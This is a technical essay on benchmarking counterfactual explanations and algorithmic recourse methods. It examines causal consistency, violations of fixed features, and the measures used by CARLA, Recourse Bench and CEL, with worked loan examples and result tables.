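A scorer can check whether a counterfactual changes someone's race by comparing the original record with the counterfactual. Checking whether the counterfactual respects cause and effect requires a third record, which describes the same person after following the advice. For example, if an applicant hasn't taken a degree, no dataset shows what her age and savings would have been if she had.

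Records of people with degrees can't supply the missing information, because those people may have differed from her before they studied. Kaddour and colleagues warn that a causal assumption often can't be tested with the available data, and sometimes can't be tested with any data.

A scorer can also go wrong by keeping too many of an applicant's current feature values fixed. An example in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* has four yes/no features, which could be a job, a workplace pension, a house and a savings account. The lender approves anyone with at least three. An applicant with none is told to find a job and open a savings account. Only people with jobs can have the pension, and half of them get one. She couldn't have had a pension without a job, so her not having one now is no evidence about whether she would get one after finding a job. The advice therefore works with probability one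 half, but a scorer that kept her pension at "no" would report that it never works.

### Where the right answer can come from

Since nobody can observe the missing record, a test has to compute it or work without it. In a fully synthetic test, researchers write every equation, generate artificial people, and rerun the equations for any action. The answers are exact, but only for the equations the researchers chose. Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) warn in *CausalProfiler* that a few hand-picked models can make a method look better than it is if they happen to match its assumptions. Their software draws causal models at random from a range the user specifies, including the number of features, the density of arrows and the type of equation.

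A semi-synthetic test first fits the equations to real records, so that the artificial people have realistic values. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* does this for six HELOC features, using an assumed graph. The fit describes people only before they act, so the paper builds two versions of the dataset from the same fitted equations. In one, people's percentiles after acting stay close to their earlier ones, and in the other they never fall. Both versions produce the same records before anyone acts, so the HELOC data can't show which is more realistic.

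The fitted model can also favour some methods. *ProCause* (2025), which evaluates methods that recommend interventions in business processes, notes that models fitted to supply the reference answers often use the same neural-network designs as the methods under test. A method that shares the fitted model's design may score well partly because it makes the same mistakes.

Other tests take a simulator or a Bayesian network from specialists. A Bayesian network is a causal graph with a probability rule for each feature. *TabStruct* (2025) uses 11 datasets with causal structures that human experts have validated. *TabCausal* (2026) offers 100 scenarios in ten fields, written with help from language models within limits set by people. Meaningful feature names make failures easier to understand, but the equations linking the features can still be wrong.

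Expert rules, such as "age can't fall", need no equations and work on real data.

| Source | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic model | Whether advice works when every equation is known | Whether real features follow those equations |
| Semi-synthetic model | Whether advice works for people with realistic records | Whether the assumed graph and individual responses are right |
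| Simulator or Bayesian network | Whether advice works under equations that specialists accept | Whether the result carries over to another field |
| Expert rules | Whether a counterfactual is impossible | Whether following the advice leads to approval |

### A worked case from 2019

*Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, by Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, tests methods with an invented model, a published Bayesian network and expert rules. It calls a counterfactual feasible if the classifier gives the desired decision, every value is possible, and the changes obey the constraints the causal model implies.

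The paper keeps the usual penalty for missing the desired decision but replaces the usual distance with

sum of d(x′ᵤ, xᵤ) over features without known causes + sum of d(x′ᵥ, fᵥ(pa′ᵥ)) over features with known causes

Here fᵥ(pa′ᵥ) is the value the causal equation predicts for feature v from the counterfactual's values for v's causes. If salary affects savings, the search compares the new savings with the savings predicted at the new salary, not with the old savings.

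When the equations are unknown, a second version of the method penalises broken rules. For the rule that age can't fall, the penalty is

−min(0, x′_age − x_age)

This is zero if age stays the same or rises, and 3 if it falls by three years. For a pair of features that should rise together, the method fits a straight line to the data, with a penalty that discourages a negative slope. It then uses this line in place of the missing equation. A third version learns from examples that a user has labelled feasible or infeasible.

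All three versions use a neural network that compresses a record and builds an altered one from it. The researchers compared them with an earlier method, CEM. It looks for small changes and uses a similar network to keep the results realistic, but it uses no causal information.

| Dataset | Records | Rule | CEM's score | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-BN, with three invented features | 10,000 | If the first two features rise, so must the third, and likewise if they fall | 0 | Labelled examples |
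| Sangiovese, a network about growing grapes | 10,000 | The numbers of sprouts and bunches must rise or fall together | About 40% | Causal equations |
| Adult, modified | 15,691 | Age and education can't fall, and if education rises, so must age | About 40% | Penalties for broken rules |

The score for Adult is the share of counterfactuals that obey the rule. For the other datasets, the constraint-feasibility score combines the share S₁ that obeys the rule for rises with the share S₂ that obeys the rule for falls:

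2 × S₁ × S₂ / (S₁ + S₂)

This harmonic mean is zero if either share is zero, so CEM's result on Simple-BN doesn't show that it broke both halves of the rule.

Nearly all counterfactuals from every method were valid, so measuring validity alone would have missed these differences. All three causal versions scored higher than CEM on each dataset where the researchers tested them. On Adult, the version that learns from labels satisfied the age rule nearly 80% of the time after 100 labelled examples. Better feasibility sometimes required larger changes, as it did for the grapes.

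The Adult result depends on an unusual sample. The researchers kept only low earners over 35 and high earners under 45, which made youth a sign of high income. The result supports their argument that a counterfactual can resemble the data and still be infeasible, but it doesn't show how often CEM would break the rule on the full dataset.

The penalties for Adult also leave out the link between education and age. Instead, the paper penalises lowering age and lowering education separately, so a 41-year-old who gains a master's degree and stays 41 incurs no penalty, although the scorer counts this as a violation. The version with penalties did best on Adult, but not by penalising this violation.

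The printed examples are for a single 41-year-old man with some college education and a blue-collar job, whose race is recorded as "Other". Two of CEM's three counterfactuals break the causal rule by giving him a master's degree without making him older. All six from the causal versions obey the rule, but they also make him white and married, while CEM changes neither feature. A benchmark therefore has to report the violation rate alongside a causal score.

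The rule is also loose, because it requires age to rise but sets no minimum increase. One of the six passes even though it gives him a professional degree at 45, only four years after he had some college education.

### Two problems with measuring distance from the equations

The paper's distance uses the value an equation predicts for an average person, so it can penalise the correct answer for an individual. In the earlier loan example, the applicant would have $28,000 in savings after her raise, but the average prediction is $25,500. The distance would penalise the record she would actually reach and give a better score to one the bank would refuse. A scorer should first work out her unobserved factor, as in the three-step calculation.

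The other problem concerns features that people change directly, such as savings after a deposit. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) argues that keeping such a feature linked to its usual causes may only preserve correlations in the data. Mahajan and colleagues deliberately keep this link, because people can rarely set a feature to any value they like. For example, rent can't exceed income. That is a good reason to limit the possible actions, but a scorer shouldn't penalise an action within those limits.

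The paper also reports a causal-edge score, based on how likely the counterfactual's values are given their causes. Its supplement defines the score as the counterfactual's log-likelihood divided by the original record's log-likelihood. If these are −3 and −1, the score is 3, even though the counterfactual is less likely than the original. A counterfactual as likely as the original would score only 1. Subtracting the log-likelihoods instead of dividing them would avoid this problem.

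### Three tests on one applicant

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender's model calculates

score = 20 for a master's degree + savings in thousands of dollars − age

and approves anyone who scores at least 0. The applicant is 30, has no master's degree and has $20,000 in savings, so her score is −10. A degree would take her two years and use up $10,000 of her savings. A benchmark could apply three tests to the advice she receives:

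- The rule test checks whether the counterfactual obeys a stated rule, here "if education rises, age must rise".
- The distance test measures how far the counterfactual lies from the record that the causal equations predict for her after the action.
- The outcome test runs the lender's model on that predicted record.

For the distance test, let x̂ be the predicted record and sᵢ the typical spread of feature i, here ten years for age and $10,000 for savings. The distance is

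sum of |x′ᵢ − x̂ᵢ| / sᵢ over all features

The table applies the tests to three counterfactuals, P, Q and R. Each includes a master's degree.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended action | Take the degree | Take the degree and save an extra $3,000 | Take the degree and save an extra $5,000 |
| Age and savings in the counterfactual | 31, $20,000 | 32, $13,000 | 30, $25,000 |
| Model's score for the counterfactual | 9 | 1 | 15 |
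| Age and savings after the action | 32, $10,000 | 32, $13,000 | 32, $15,000 |
| Rule test | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Distance | 1.1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Outcome test | Fail (−2) | Pass (1) | Pass (3) |

The model approves all three counterfactuals as written, so an ordinary validity score would be 100%. P also passes the rule test, because age rises with education. But if the applicant takes the action recommended in P, the lender will refuse her again. A stricter rule requiring two extra years would reject P but still accept a version with an age of 32 and savings of $20,000, which would recommend the same action and lead to the same refusal.

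R breaks the rule, and its distance is slightly larger than P's, but the applicant would still get the loan by following its advice. Her record by then would just differ from the one R describes. The distance test is therefore useful for finding misleading descriptions, but only the outcome test shows whether the advice would get her approved. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* defines validity in this stricter way, using the features a person would have after acting.

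A scorer needs to know the action to run the outcome test. Q's counterfactual has $7,000 less in savings than the applicant has today, so a scorer comparing the two records couldn't tell that she has to save an extra $3,000. A benchmark should require every method to return the action as well as the counterfactual.

A method can score well on the rule test while breaking the rule in every case where it applies. Suppose a method raises education in five of 100 counterfactuals and never raises age. The other 95 can't break the rule, so the method scores 95%. Its score on the five cases where the rule applies is zero, and a benchmark should report that figure too.

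These tests don't show whether an applicant becomes more likely to repay. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) distinguishes ordinary causal recourse from a version that aims to improve the actual outcome the model predicts. A benchmark could score improvement in repayment separately if its causal model includes repayment.

### When the method and the scorer share a graph

Mahajan and colleagues gave one version of their method causal equations from the same model they used for scoring, while CEM received no causal information. The comparison shows that causal information helps, but not how well the method would do if the equations were slightly wrong.

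In the 20-feature simulations by Li and colleagues, all the advice from the stricter version of their method worked under the true model when the method had exact equations for each graph. When it had to estimate the equations from 128 records, an average of 78% of the advice worked with linear regression and 77% with Gaussian processes. The simulated people differed between these experiments, but a similar share received advice (34% to 36%).

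In another experiment, the researchers drew one candidate graph at random for each person and searched for advice using only that graph. This produced 15,574 recommendations across 21 settings. All of them passed when checked against the graph used in the search, so a benchmark that let each method supply its own graph would have given this method a perfect score. But only 65% worked under the true model. Some of the failures came from badly estimated equations, not from the choice of graph.

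Benchmark designers should keep the true equations hidden and state whether each method received no causal information, a few rules, a graph or full equations. Panayiotou and colleagues make this possible by separating the true causal model from the graph and assumptions that a method uses. Researchers can then deliberately supply a wrong graph and measure how much performance falls.

### When the scorer's graph is wrong

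If the scorer's own graph is wrong, the benchmark can reward bad advice. Suppose the scorer's graph for the 30-year-old applicant leaves out the fact that studying uses up savings. The scorer then predicts that P's advice will leave her aged 32 with $20,000, which gives a score of 8, so P passes the outcome test. P also requires less of her than Q or R, so it looks like the best advice of the three.

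Li and colleagues measured a similar effect with 500 simulated people and 20 candidate graphs. Their method accepted an action if the graphs under which it worked together carried at least 80% of the weight, and they then changed the weights.

| Weights | People who received advice | People whose advice worked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all graphs | 205 | 162 |
| 80% on the true graph | 236 | 236 |
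| 80% on a misleading graph | 258 | 38 |

A benchmark that scored with the misleading weights would accept all 258 recommendations in the last row and rank that search first. The researchers chose the misleading graph because it exaggerated the benefits of easy actions, so an ordinary mistake would probably do less damage. But people running a real benchmark couldn't see the last column, and they couldn't detect the mistake from the rest of the table.

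### When the equations are too simple

A test can give misleading results even with a correct graph if its equations are much simpler than real life. Panayiotou and colleagues point out that synthetic tests often use linear equations or additive noise. They also cite earlier work in which small changes to the equations greatly altered the ranking of methods.

Results from Li and colleagues show that the ranking of methods can change from one simulation to another. In a loan simulation where applicants could add directly to their savings, all 970 recommendations based on linear regression worked, compared with 925 of 937 based on Gaussian processes. In a non-linear simulation with three features, only 645 of 995 worked with linear regression, compared with 888 of 893 with Gaussian processes. The two approaches used different measures of cost and different search settings, so this isn't a clean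 comparison. Still, the loan results alone would give no reason to avoid linear regression.

A benchmark should include several kinds of equation and report results for each kind separately. If a method does well only when the equations are linear, readers need to know that before they use it on lending data. Good results across many kinds of equation are more reassuring, but they don't predict a success rate for real applicants. Predicting that rate would require records of people before and after they followed the advice.

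No test suite from 2025 or 2026 appears to offer all of this for recourse. The software by Panayiotou and colleagues tests whether methods can estimate the effect of a given action, not whether they can find an action that reverses a decision. *TabStruct* evaluates programs that generate artificial data, and *TabCausal* evaluates programs that infer causal graphs. The recourse benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues uses real datasets whose true equations are unknown. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* reports experiments on semi-synthetic and real data, but assumes the causal model is available. The experiments by Li and colleagues come closest, because they hide the true model from the method and vary the candidate graphs.

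### Scoring under several plausible graphs

When experts can't agree on one causal graph, a benchmark should apply the outcome test under each graph they consider plausible and report the lowest, median and highest success rates, along with the share of people who received advice. Li and colleagues also recommend listing the graphs under which each recommendation fails. For the 30-year-old applicant, P works if studying leaves savings unchanged but fails if it uses them up, while Q and R work either way.

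Averaging the model's scores across graphs is a poor substitute for requiring approval under every graph. In a simulation with three features, Li and colleagues first accepted any action whose average score reached the approval threshold. Under this rule, 99.3% of people received advice, but only 4% of the advice worked under the true model, because a very high score under one graph could make up for refusals under several others. When they required approval under every graph, 91.7% of people received advice and all of it worked.

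A benchmark that reports only the lowest success rate can also mislead. The next table gives fuller results for the earlier loan simulation in which 1,000 applicants couldn't add directly to their savings.

| Requirement during the search | Received advice | Advice worked under the true model | Advice passed a new check under all eight graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval under all eight graphs | 19 | 17 | 15 |
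| Approval under at least four graphs | 202 | 186 | 13 |

The looser search helped 11 times as many people as the strict search, and 92% of its advice worked. But a benchmark that ranked the searches by the share of advice that passed under all eight graphs would put the strict search first, with 79% to the looser search's 6%.

The lowest score also depends on how many graphs are on the list. Li and colleagues showed this with a constructed example of 100 artificial applicants and 20 graphs. Every applicant had an action that worked under all of the first 15 graphs. As they added the last five graphs one at a time, the number of applicants with an action that worked under every graph so far fell to 95, 66, 38, 9 and finally 0.

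Benchmark designers should therefore fix the list of causal graphs before testing any method and give a reason for including each one. They can leave out graphs with impossible arrows, such as one from income to age. If one method then beats another under every remaining graph, experts' disagreement about the graph doesn't affect the ranking. If the order depends on the graph, designers should leave the two methods unranked and report which arrows change the result, so that experts know which causal question to settle first.

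## What existing benchmarks measure and leave out

To test whether people could follow a method's advice, a benchmark has to state which features are fixed, give that list to every method, count the changes that violate it, and work out what else would change if someone followed the advice. CARLA counted such violations in 2021. Two benchmarks from mid-2026, Recourse Bench and CEL, record which features may change but leave violations out of their main measures. None of the three papers reports a general test of causal consistency.

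### Early comparisons

In 2020, Verma and colleagues compared methods by checking each paper against the same set of desirable properties, including actionability and causality. They didn't run any code, so their comparison shows what each method is designed to do, but not how often its counterfactuals change a person's race.

Their review also extends Wachter and colleagues' search problem one property at a time, ending with

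minimise over x′ in A, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) + g(x′ − x) + l(x′; X)

Here A stands for what is actionable, g penalises changing many features, and l penalises counterfactuals that are unlike the training data X. The review lists causality next, but it says only that a counterfactual should maintain any known causal relations and adds no term for this to the formula. A search that uses the formula as printed would therefore ignore causal relations.

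Existing benchmarks tend to measure distance, sparsity and plausibility and leave out actionability and causality. The first three are easy to score because their formulas work on any dataset. Scoring actionability requires a list of which features can be changed in each dataset, and scoring causality also requires a causal model.

Furman and colleagues, who published CEL in July 2026, point out that studies differ in how they split and encode the data, which models they explain and which constraints they set. One method may therefore look better than another only because of the set-up. They cite a 2021 benchmarking study by de Oliveira and Martens, which compared ten methods on 22 datasets. Drawing on a 2024 review by Guidotti, Furman and colleagues say that an actionable counterfactual must modify only features that someone can feasibly change.

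### CARLA's violation scores

CARLA reports the size of each change, the number of forbidden and unnecessary changes, the success rate and the running time. It also reports yNN, the share of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours that the model puts in the same class.

Pawelczyk and colleagues define the violation score as the number of times a method breaks the user's constraints, which could mean a total or an average. Their published scores include fractions, so they can't be totals, and some are above 1, so they can't be shares. CARLA's sample notebook gives a whole number for each person, so the published scores must be the average number of violations per counterfactual.

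The table shows the results for a neural network on Adult, with age, sex and race fixed. AR-LIME applies the tool from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* to a linear approximation of the network. CLUE searches for counterfactuals that the model classifies with little uncertainty. CEM-VAE adds an autoencoder to CEM to make the results more realistic. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it.

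| Method | Can it fix features, according to the paper? | Violation count | Unnecessary changes | Success rate | Possible constrained success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | Yes | 0.09 | 3.77 | 100% | 91% to 97% |
| AR-LIME | Yes | 0.14 | 0.00 | 28% | At most 28% |
| DiCE | Yes | 0.17 | 0.53 | 100% | 83% to 94% |
| CEM | No | 0.66 | 3.96 | 100% | 34% to 78% |
| Wachter | No | 0.83 | 4.45 | 50% | At most 50% |
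| CLUE | No | 1.28 | 8.05 | 100% | 0% to 57% |
| REVISE | Binary features | 1.33 | 8.65 | 100% | 0% to 56% |
| FACE (nearest neighbours) | Binary features | 1.41 | 5.11 | 100% | 0% to 53% |
| FACE (fixed radius) | Binary features | 1.45 | 5.19 | 99% | 0% to 52% |
| CEM-VAE | No | 1.82 | 9.68 | 100% | 0% to 39% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. CEM's counterfactuals contain 0.66 forbidden changes on average. If each faulty counterfactual changes one of the three fixed features, 66% are faulty, and if each changes all three, 22% are. So between 34% and 78% of people received usable advice.

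These ranges are wide because CARLA reports validity and violations separately. They still show that the violation count alone can mislead. AR-LIME has the second-lowest count, slightly lower than DiCE's, but it gave usable advice to at most 28% of people, while DiCE gave it to at least 83%.

The calculation assumes that CARLA counts original features and not encoded columns, which the paper doesn't specify. The COMPAS results leave some doubt. The paper's dataset summary lists only sex and race as fixed in COMPAS, which should limit the average to 2 violations, but CEM-VAE averages 2.14 there with logistic regression. The appendix adds age to the fixed features, which would explain the score, but so would counting encoded columns. Growing Spheres' minimum of 91% holds either way, because the share of faulty counterfactuals can't exceed the average number of violations.

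The score also covers only fixed features. If a counterfactual for the Adult dataset lowers someone's education from a master's degree to a bachelor's, CARLA counts no violation because education isn't listed as fixed.

### Why realistic counterfactuals broke more rules

The five methods at the bottom of the table all use the distribution of the data to make their counterfactuals more realistic. Pawelczyk and colleagues don't discuss why these methods have high violation counts, but the way the methods work probably explains them.

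FACE returns a record from the dataset, so unless the search is restricted, the applicant receives another person's age, sex and race along with that person's income. CLUE, REVISE and CEM-VAE use autoencoders, which rarely reconstruct a record exactly. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that this is why CLUE and REVISE change so many features. Inexact reconstruction would also alter fixed features.

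CEM can be compared with and without the autoencoder, but only roughly, because the researchers also changed the weights on the penalties that keep changes small. With the autoencoder, its violation count on Adult rose from 0.66 to 1.82 for the neural network and from 0.66 to 1.80 for logistic regression. On COMPAS, the counts rose from 0.43 to 1.98 and from 0.99 to 2.14, respectively. But on Give Me Some Credit, where only age was fixed, the count barely changed for the neural network and fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for logistic regression.

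A method that changes many features doesn't have to change forbidden ones. On Adult, Growing Spheres made almost as many unnecessary changes as CEM (3.77 and 3.96) but had about a seventh as many violations. Growing Spheres leaves fixed features out of its search, while CEM has no way to fix a feature. Realistic methods could probably reduce their violations by leaving fixed features out of their search too.

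CARLA's test for unnecessary changes could make its violation score more informative. The test restores one feature at a time to its original value and checks whether the model still gives the desired decision. If an applicant is still approved after their original sex is restored, the program can repair the advice by dropping that change. Otherwise, the advice depended on the change of sex, which an auditor would want to know. CARLA scores both violations and unnecessary changes but doesn't report how many forbidden changes were unnecessary.

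### Why supposedly fixed features still changed

Growing Spheres, DiCE and AR-LIME can all keep features fixed, so their violation counts should be zero. The paper doesn't explain why the counts are above zero, and there may be more than one reason.

The way CARLA compares records is a likely cause of the counts for Growing Spheres. The method's count on Give Me Some Credit is 0.17 with both the neural network and logistic regression, and the counts for the two models are also close on Adult (0.09 and 0.10) and COMPAS (0.03 and 0.02). If the search itself were changing fixed features, the counts would probably vary more between models. An error in scaling ages and converting them back would affect mostly the same people whichever model was used. Rescoring the counterfactuals with a small tolerance would test this explanation.

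On COMPAS, DiCE averages 1.03 violations with the neural network and 0.90 with logistic regression. Rounding can't explain these results. DiCE couldn't have made about one forbidden change per person if it had kept sex and race fixed. In the paper's appendix, the researchers describe how they tuned DiCE's weights for distance and diversity, but they don't mention any constraint settings. They may not have given DiCE the list of fixed features for this experiment.

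The information about what each method can do is also unreliable. In the summary table of their published NeurIPS paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues list REVISE as able to hold binary features fixed, but in the text they write that it can't handle immutable features at all.

Recourse Bench and CARLA classify some of the same methods differently. Recourse Bench's overview marks 17 of its 27 methods as supporting unconditional actionability rules, and six as also supporting conditional ones. The 17 include Wachter and colleagues' method but not Growing Spheres, while CARLA classifies these two the other way around. Different implementations may explain this.

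### Causal methods without a causal score

Pawelczyk and colleagues left causal methods out of the 2021 comparison because these methods usually need the true causal graph, which is rarely available. They planned to add such methods later, and their library, CARLA, now includes one. *Causal Recourse*, a notebook in its documentation, generates 10,000 artificial records with three features from a structural causal model, then searches for recourse for five people. It gives the search method the same causal model that generated the data.

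The notebook prints the resulting records but no score for causal consistency. It also shows the original records for three of the five people. In all three cases, the third feature stays the same to six decimal places while at least one other feature changes, in one case from 1.61 to 4.88. If the third feature depends on the features that changed, these records leave out the action's side effects, and running the model on them wouldn't show whether the advice works.

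CHARM Lab maintains a recourse library that builds on CARLA. It lists 24 methods, including causal recourse, and still includes a measure of constraint violations. The library gives each method a badge from 0 to 3 for how much of the original paper's results its implementation reproduces. Causal recourse has a badge of 0, meaning it is implemented but has no support for reproducing the results.

The library's documentation also warns that the software blanks out counterfactuals that fail to change the model's decision. A blank record has no features to compare with the original, so the violation score presumably omits any forbidden changes it contained. The score would therefore be incomplete for a method that often fails and changes people's race in the failed attempts.

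### Recourse Bench

Many of the methods in CHARM Lab's library also appear in Recourse Bench, which Ahmed and colleagues published in June 2026. They tested about 200 combinations of method, model and dataset. Their five main measures are validity, distance, the number of columns changed, the distance to the nearest training records, and running time.

Sex and age are immutable in the benchmark's version of Adult, but none of the five measures checks whether they changed. The benchmark's website ranks methods by an overall score that combines measures. A forbidden change doesn't directly lower a method's score, and may raise it by shortening the distance, as making Alice ten years younger would.

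Ahmed and colleagues did test some constraints when they checked whether their software could reproduce the claims of the original papers. They counted a figure as reproduced if it was within 15% of the published one. Three of the 27 reproduction logs report results for constraints:

- For the method by Mahajan and colleagues, all 32 figures for constraint feasibility and distance on Adult matched, most of them within 1%.
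- For CFRL, which trains a network to generate counterfactuals, the result for keeping features fixed matched closely, but only three of seven figures matched overall.
- For Feature Tweak, which works on models built from decision trees, a test on three artificial records found no changes to fixed features.

The first result is good evidence that the software runs Mahajan and colleagues' method correctly, but it doesn't make their test any stricter. The logs for the other 24 methods contain no comparable check of feature constraints.

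Leaving constraints out of the main results puts Mahajan and colleagues' method at a disadvantage. With the linear model, it makes the largest changes on both COMPAS and Credit, with average distances of 1.67 and 2.14, but it also has the best plausibility score on both datasets. The method makes larger changes to satisfy causal constraints, and the benchmark reports the size of those changes but not whether they satisfy the constraints.

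Recourse Bench and CARLA use the name "yNN" for different measures, which can mislead readers who compare their results. In CARLA, it is the share of neighbours in the same class, and higher is better, while in Recourse Bench it is the distance to the neighbours, and lower is better. For sparsity, CARLA reports the share of input columns that changed, and Recourse Bench reports the number.

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the COMPAS experiments with four random samples of people to check whether their results were stable. They conclude that the results vary little, but some averages are far from those in their main table. With the neural network, the validity of Mahajan and colleagues' method is 38% in the main table and averages 77% across the four samples, with a standard deviation of only three percentage points. DiCE's average distance with the linear model is 0.35 in the main table and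 1.25 in the repeated runs. Random sampling is unlikely to explain differences this large, so the two sets of runs may have used different settings.

### What the column counts suggest

The sparsity results in Recourse Bench give indirect evidence that some methods changed forbidden features. The table shows the average number of columns each method changed with the linear model. The first four methods aim to account for future changes to the model.

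| Method | Adult (51 columns) | COMPAS (7 columns) | Credit (20 columns) | Average distance on Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaPROAR | 51 | 7 | 20 | 0.16 |
| PROBE | 51 | 7 | 20 | 0.27 |
| RBR | 51 | 7 | 20 | 0.24 |
| ROAR | 51 | 7 | 20 | 0.24 |
| LARR | 42.5 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 0.30 |
| Wachter | 4.0 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 0.08 |
| CoGS | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 |

On Adult, ClaPROAR, PROBE, RBR and ROAR must have changed all 51 columns in every counterfactual they produced, because an average can equal the maximum only if every counterfactual reaches it. If those columns include sex and age, the four methods changed both every time.

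The results for Boston Housing support this reading. Every feature in that dataset is free to change, and the same four methods change all 21 columns. On the other datasets, they would have changed fewer than the maximum number of columns if they had obeyed the lists. The lists seem to have had no effect on these methods, although the benchmark's overview marks PROBE, RBR and ROAR as supporting actionability rules.

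Three more methods probably changed forbidden columns on COMPAS. Age group, sex and race take up at least three of the seven columns, so at most four may change, and an average above four means that at least some of the counterfactuals changed a forbidden column. LARR changes 4.7 columns on average with the linear model. With the neural network, SNS averages 5.0 and TReX averages 4.7.

This is an inference from summary tables, and it depends on what the columns contain. Ahmed and colleagues say that fixing the demographic features in COMPAS and leaving criminal history free results in seven encoded features, but their discussion refers to "7 actionable features". If all seven columns described criminal history, changing them would break no rule. The same would be true of Adult if the benchmark had removed sex and age before counting the columns.

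Even then, the counterfactuals from the first four methods would be faulty. A change of occupation alters only two of the occupation columns, by 1 each, so a valid record can't differ from the original in every column, and switching any category gives a distance of at least 1.41. These methods average distances between 0.16 and 0.27, so most of their counterfactuals must contain fractions, such as 0.02 of an occupation.

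Each change may be small. If ClaPROAR's average distance on Adult were spread evenly over the 51 columns, each column would change by about 0.023, which is about 1.7 years for ages scaled from 17 to 90. Even so, some counterfactuals that now count as valid might fail once the benchmark restored age and sex to their original values and turned the fractions back into real categories.

A likely cause is that gradient methods move every column that affects the model's score unless the program sets some gradient entries to zero. Wachter and colleagues' method also uses gradients but changes far fewer columns, perhaps because its distance measure favours changing only a few.

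A method can change few columns and still break the rules. CoGS changes one column per person on COMPAS, and that column could be prior offences or race. The benchmark's code is public, so researchers could find out by saving each counterfactual and checking whether sex, age or race changed. These results justify that check but don't prove a violation.

### CEL

CEL covers 14 methods and 18 datasets. Furman and colleagues criticise CARLA for not fixing the constraint settings across experiments, and CEL is meant to standardise them.

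However, the paper's main measures are validity, distance, sparsity and plausibility, and its charts show running time. It says these measures help ensure "high-quality, actionable, and realistic explanations", but none of them checks actionability. A counterfactual that changes only a person's sex could do well on all four.

CEL has a stronger experimental design than Recourse Bench in some ways. It splits each dataset into five parts and tests the methods on each part in turn, after training the model on the other four. It generates counterfactuals for every test record that doesn't already have the desired prediction, whereas Recourse Bench uses at most 50 records. Larger samples would make violation rates more precise.

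Furman and colleagues report that, among the methods that explain individual decisions, DiCE changes the fewest features and CADEX makes the smallest changes overall. C-CHVAE and PPCEF reach the desired decision most consistently, and their counterfactuals also fit the data well. In CARLA, the methods that followed the data most closely tended to make the most forbidden changes. Like those methods, C-CHVAE uses an autoencoder, and it made at least one forbidden change for each of the five people in CARLA's sample notebook. CEL's published results don't show whether C-CHVAE made forbidden changes in that benchmark.

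CEL also includes methods that recommend the same kind of change to many people. AReS, which looks for rules that apply to a whole dataset, reached the desired decision for only 17% of people on Adult. GLANCE, which can tailor its advice to subgroups, did much better. Averages can hide the problem that a change may be possible for most of a group but not for all of it. For example, people who already have a doctorate can't follow a recommendation to gain one level of education. A benchmark should therefore check group advice against each person's action set.

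Only about half of CEL's datasets describe people. The others include handwritten digits, wines, concrete and yachts. They are useful for testing a method on different kinds of data, but it makes little sense to ask whether a pixel is actionable. If CEL added a violation score, averaging it over all 18 datasets would mix meaningful results with arbitrary ones. CEL should report the score only for datasets where someone could act on the counterfactual.

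### Reasons for leaving constraints out

A violation score is worth reporting even when every method receives the feature list, because a score of zero confirms that the software applied the rules. Methods that guarantee that the constraints are met should always score zero, but CARLA found violations even in methods that can fix features, and the column counts in Recourse Bench suggest the same problem.

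Another reason for caution is that a violation score would make a benchmark's ranking depend on a disputed feature list. But setting up the datasets in Recourse Bench and CEL already required choosing such lists. These choices affect the results of any method that obeys them, and leaving out the score makes their influence harder to see without removing it.

The objection to causal tests is stronger, because nobody knows the true causal model behind Adult or COMPAS. A benchmark could still run them on artificial data, like the records in CARLA's notebook. Ahmed and colleagues plan to add causal methods, causal graphs and specialised evaluations to Recourse Bench.

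Adding violation scores would take much less work. CEL already converts counterfactuals back to their original features and lets users add their own measures. The designers of Recourse Bench added tests for diversity and for whether advice still works after the model changes, without altering the rest of the software. A test for forbidden changes could be added the same way.

A causal test in Recourse Bench would need more than an extra measure, because the benchmark only requires each method to output a counterfactual, not the action that leads to it.

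The last table compares the three benchmarks with CHARM Lab's library and two narrower studies. Kothari and colleagues tested search tools against full action sets, and Panayiotou and colleagues built software for testing estimates of causal effects.

| Source | States which features may change | Makes every method obey | Scores violations | Tests causal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues (CARLA) | Yes | No | Yes, as an average count | No; the later software adds a causal method |
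| CHARM Lab | Not described | Not described | Yes | No; includes a causal method |
| Ahmed and colleagues (Recourse Bench) | Yes | Probably not | Only in some reproduction logs | Only through one method's reproduction log; more planned |
| Furman and colleagues (CEL) | Stored in the software | Not reported | Not in the main measures | No |
| Kothari and colleagues | Yes, with rules that link features | No; checks the advice afterwards | Yes, as a share of people | No |
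| Panayiotou and colleagues | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, but not for recourse |
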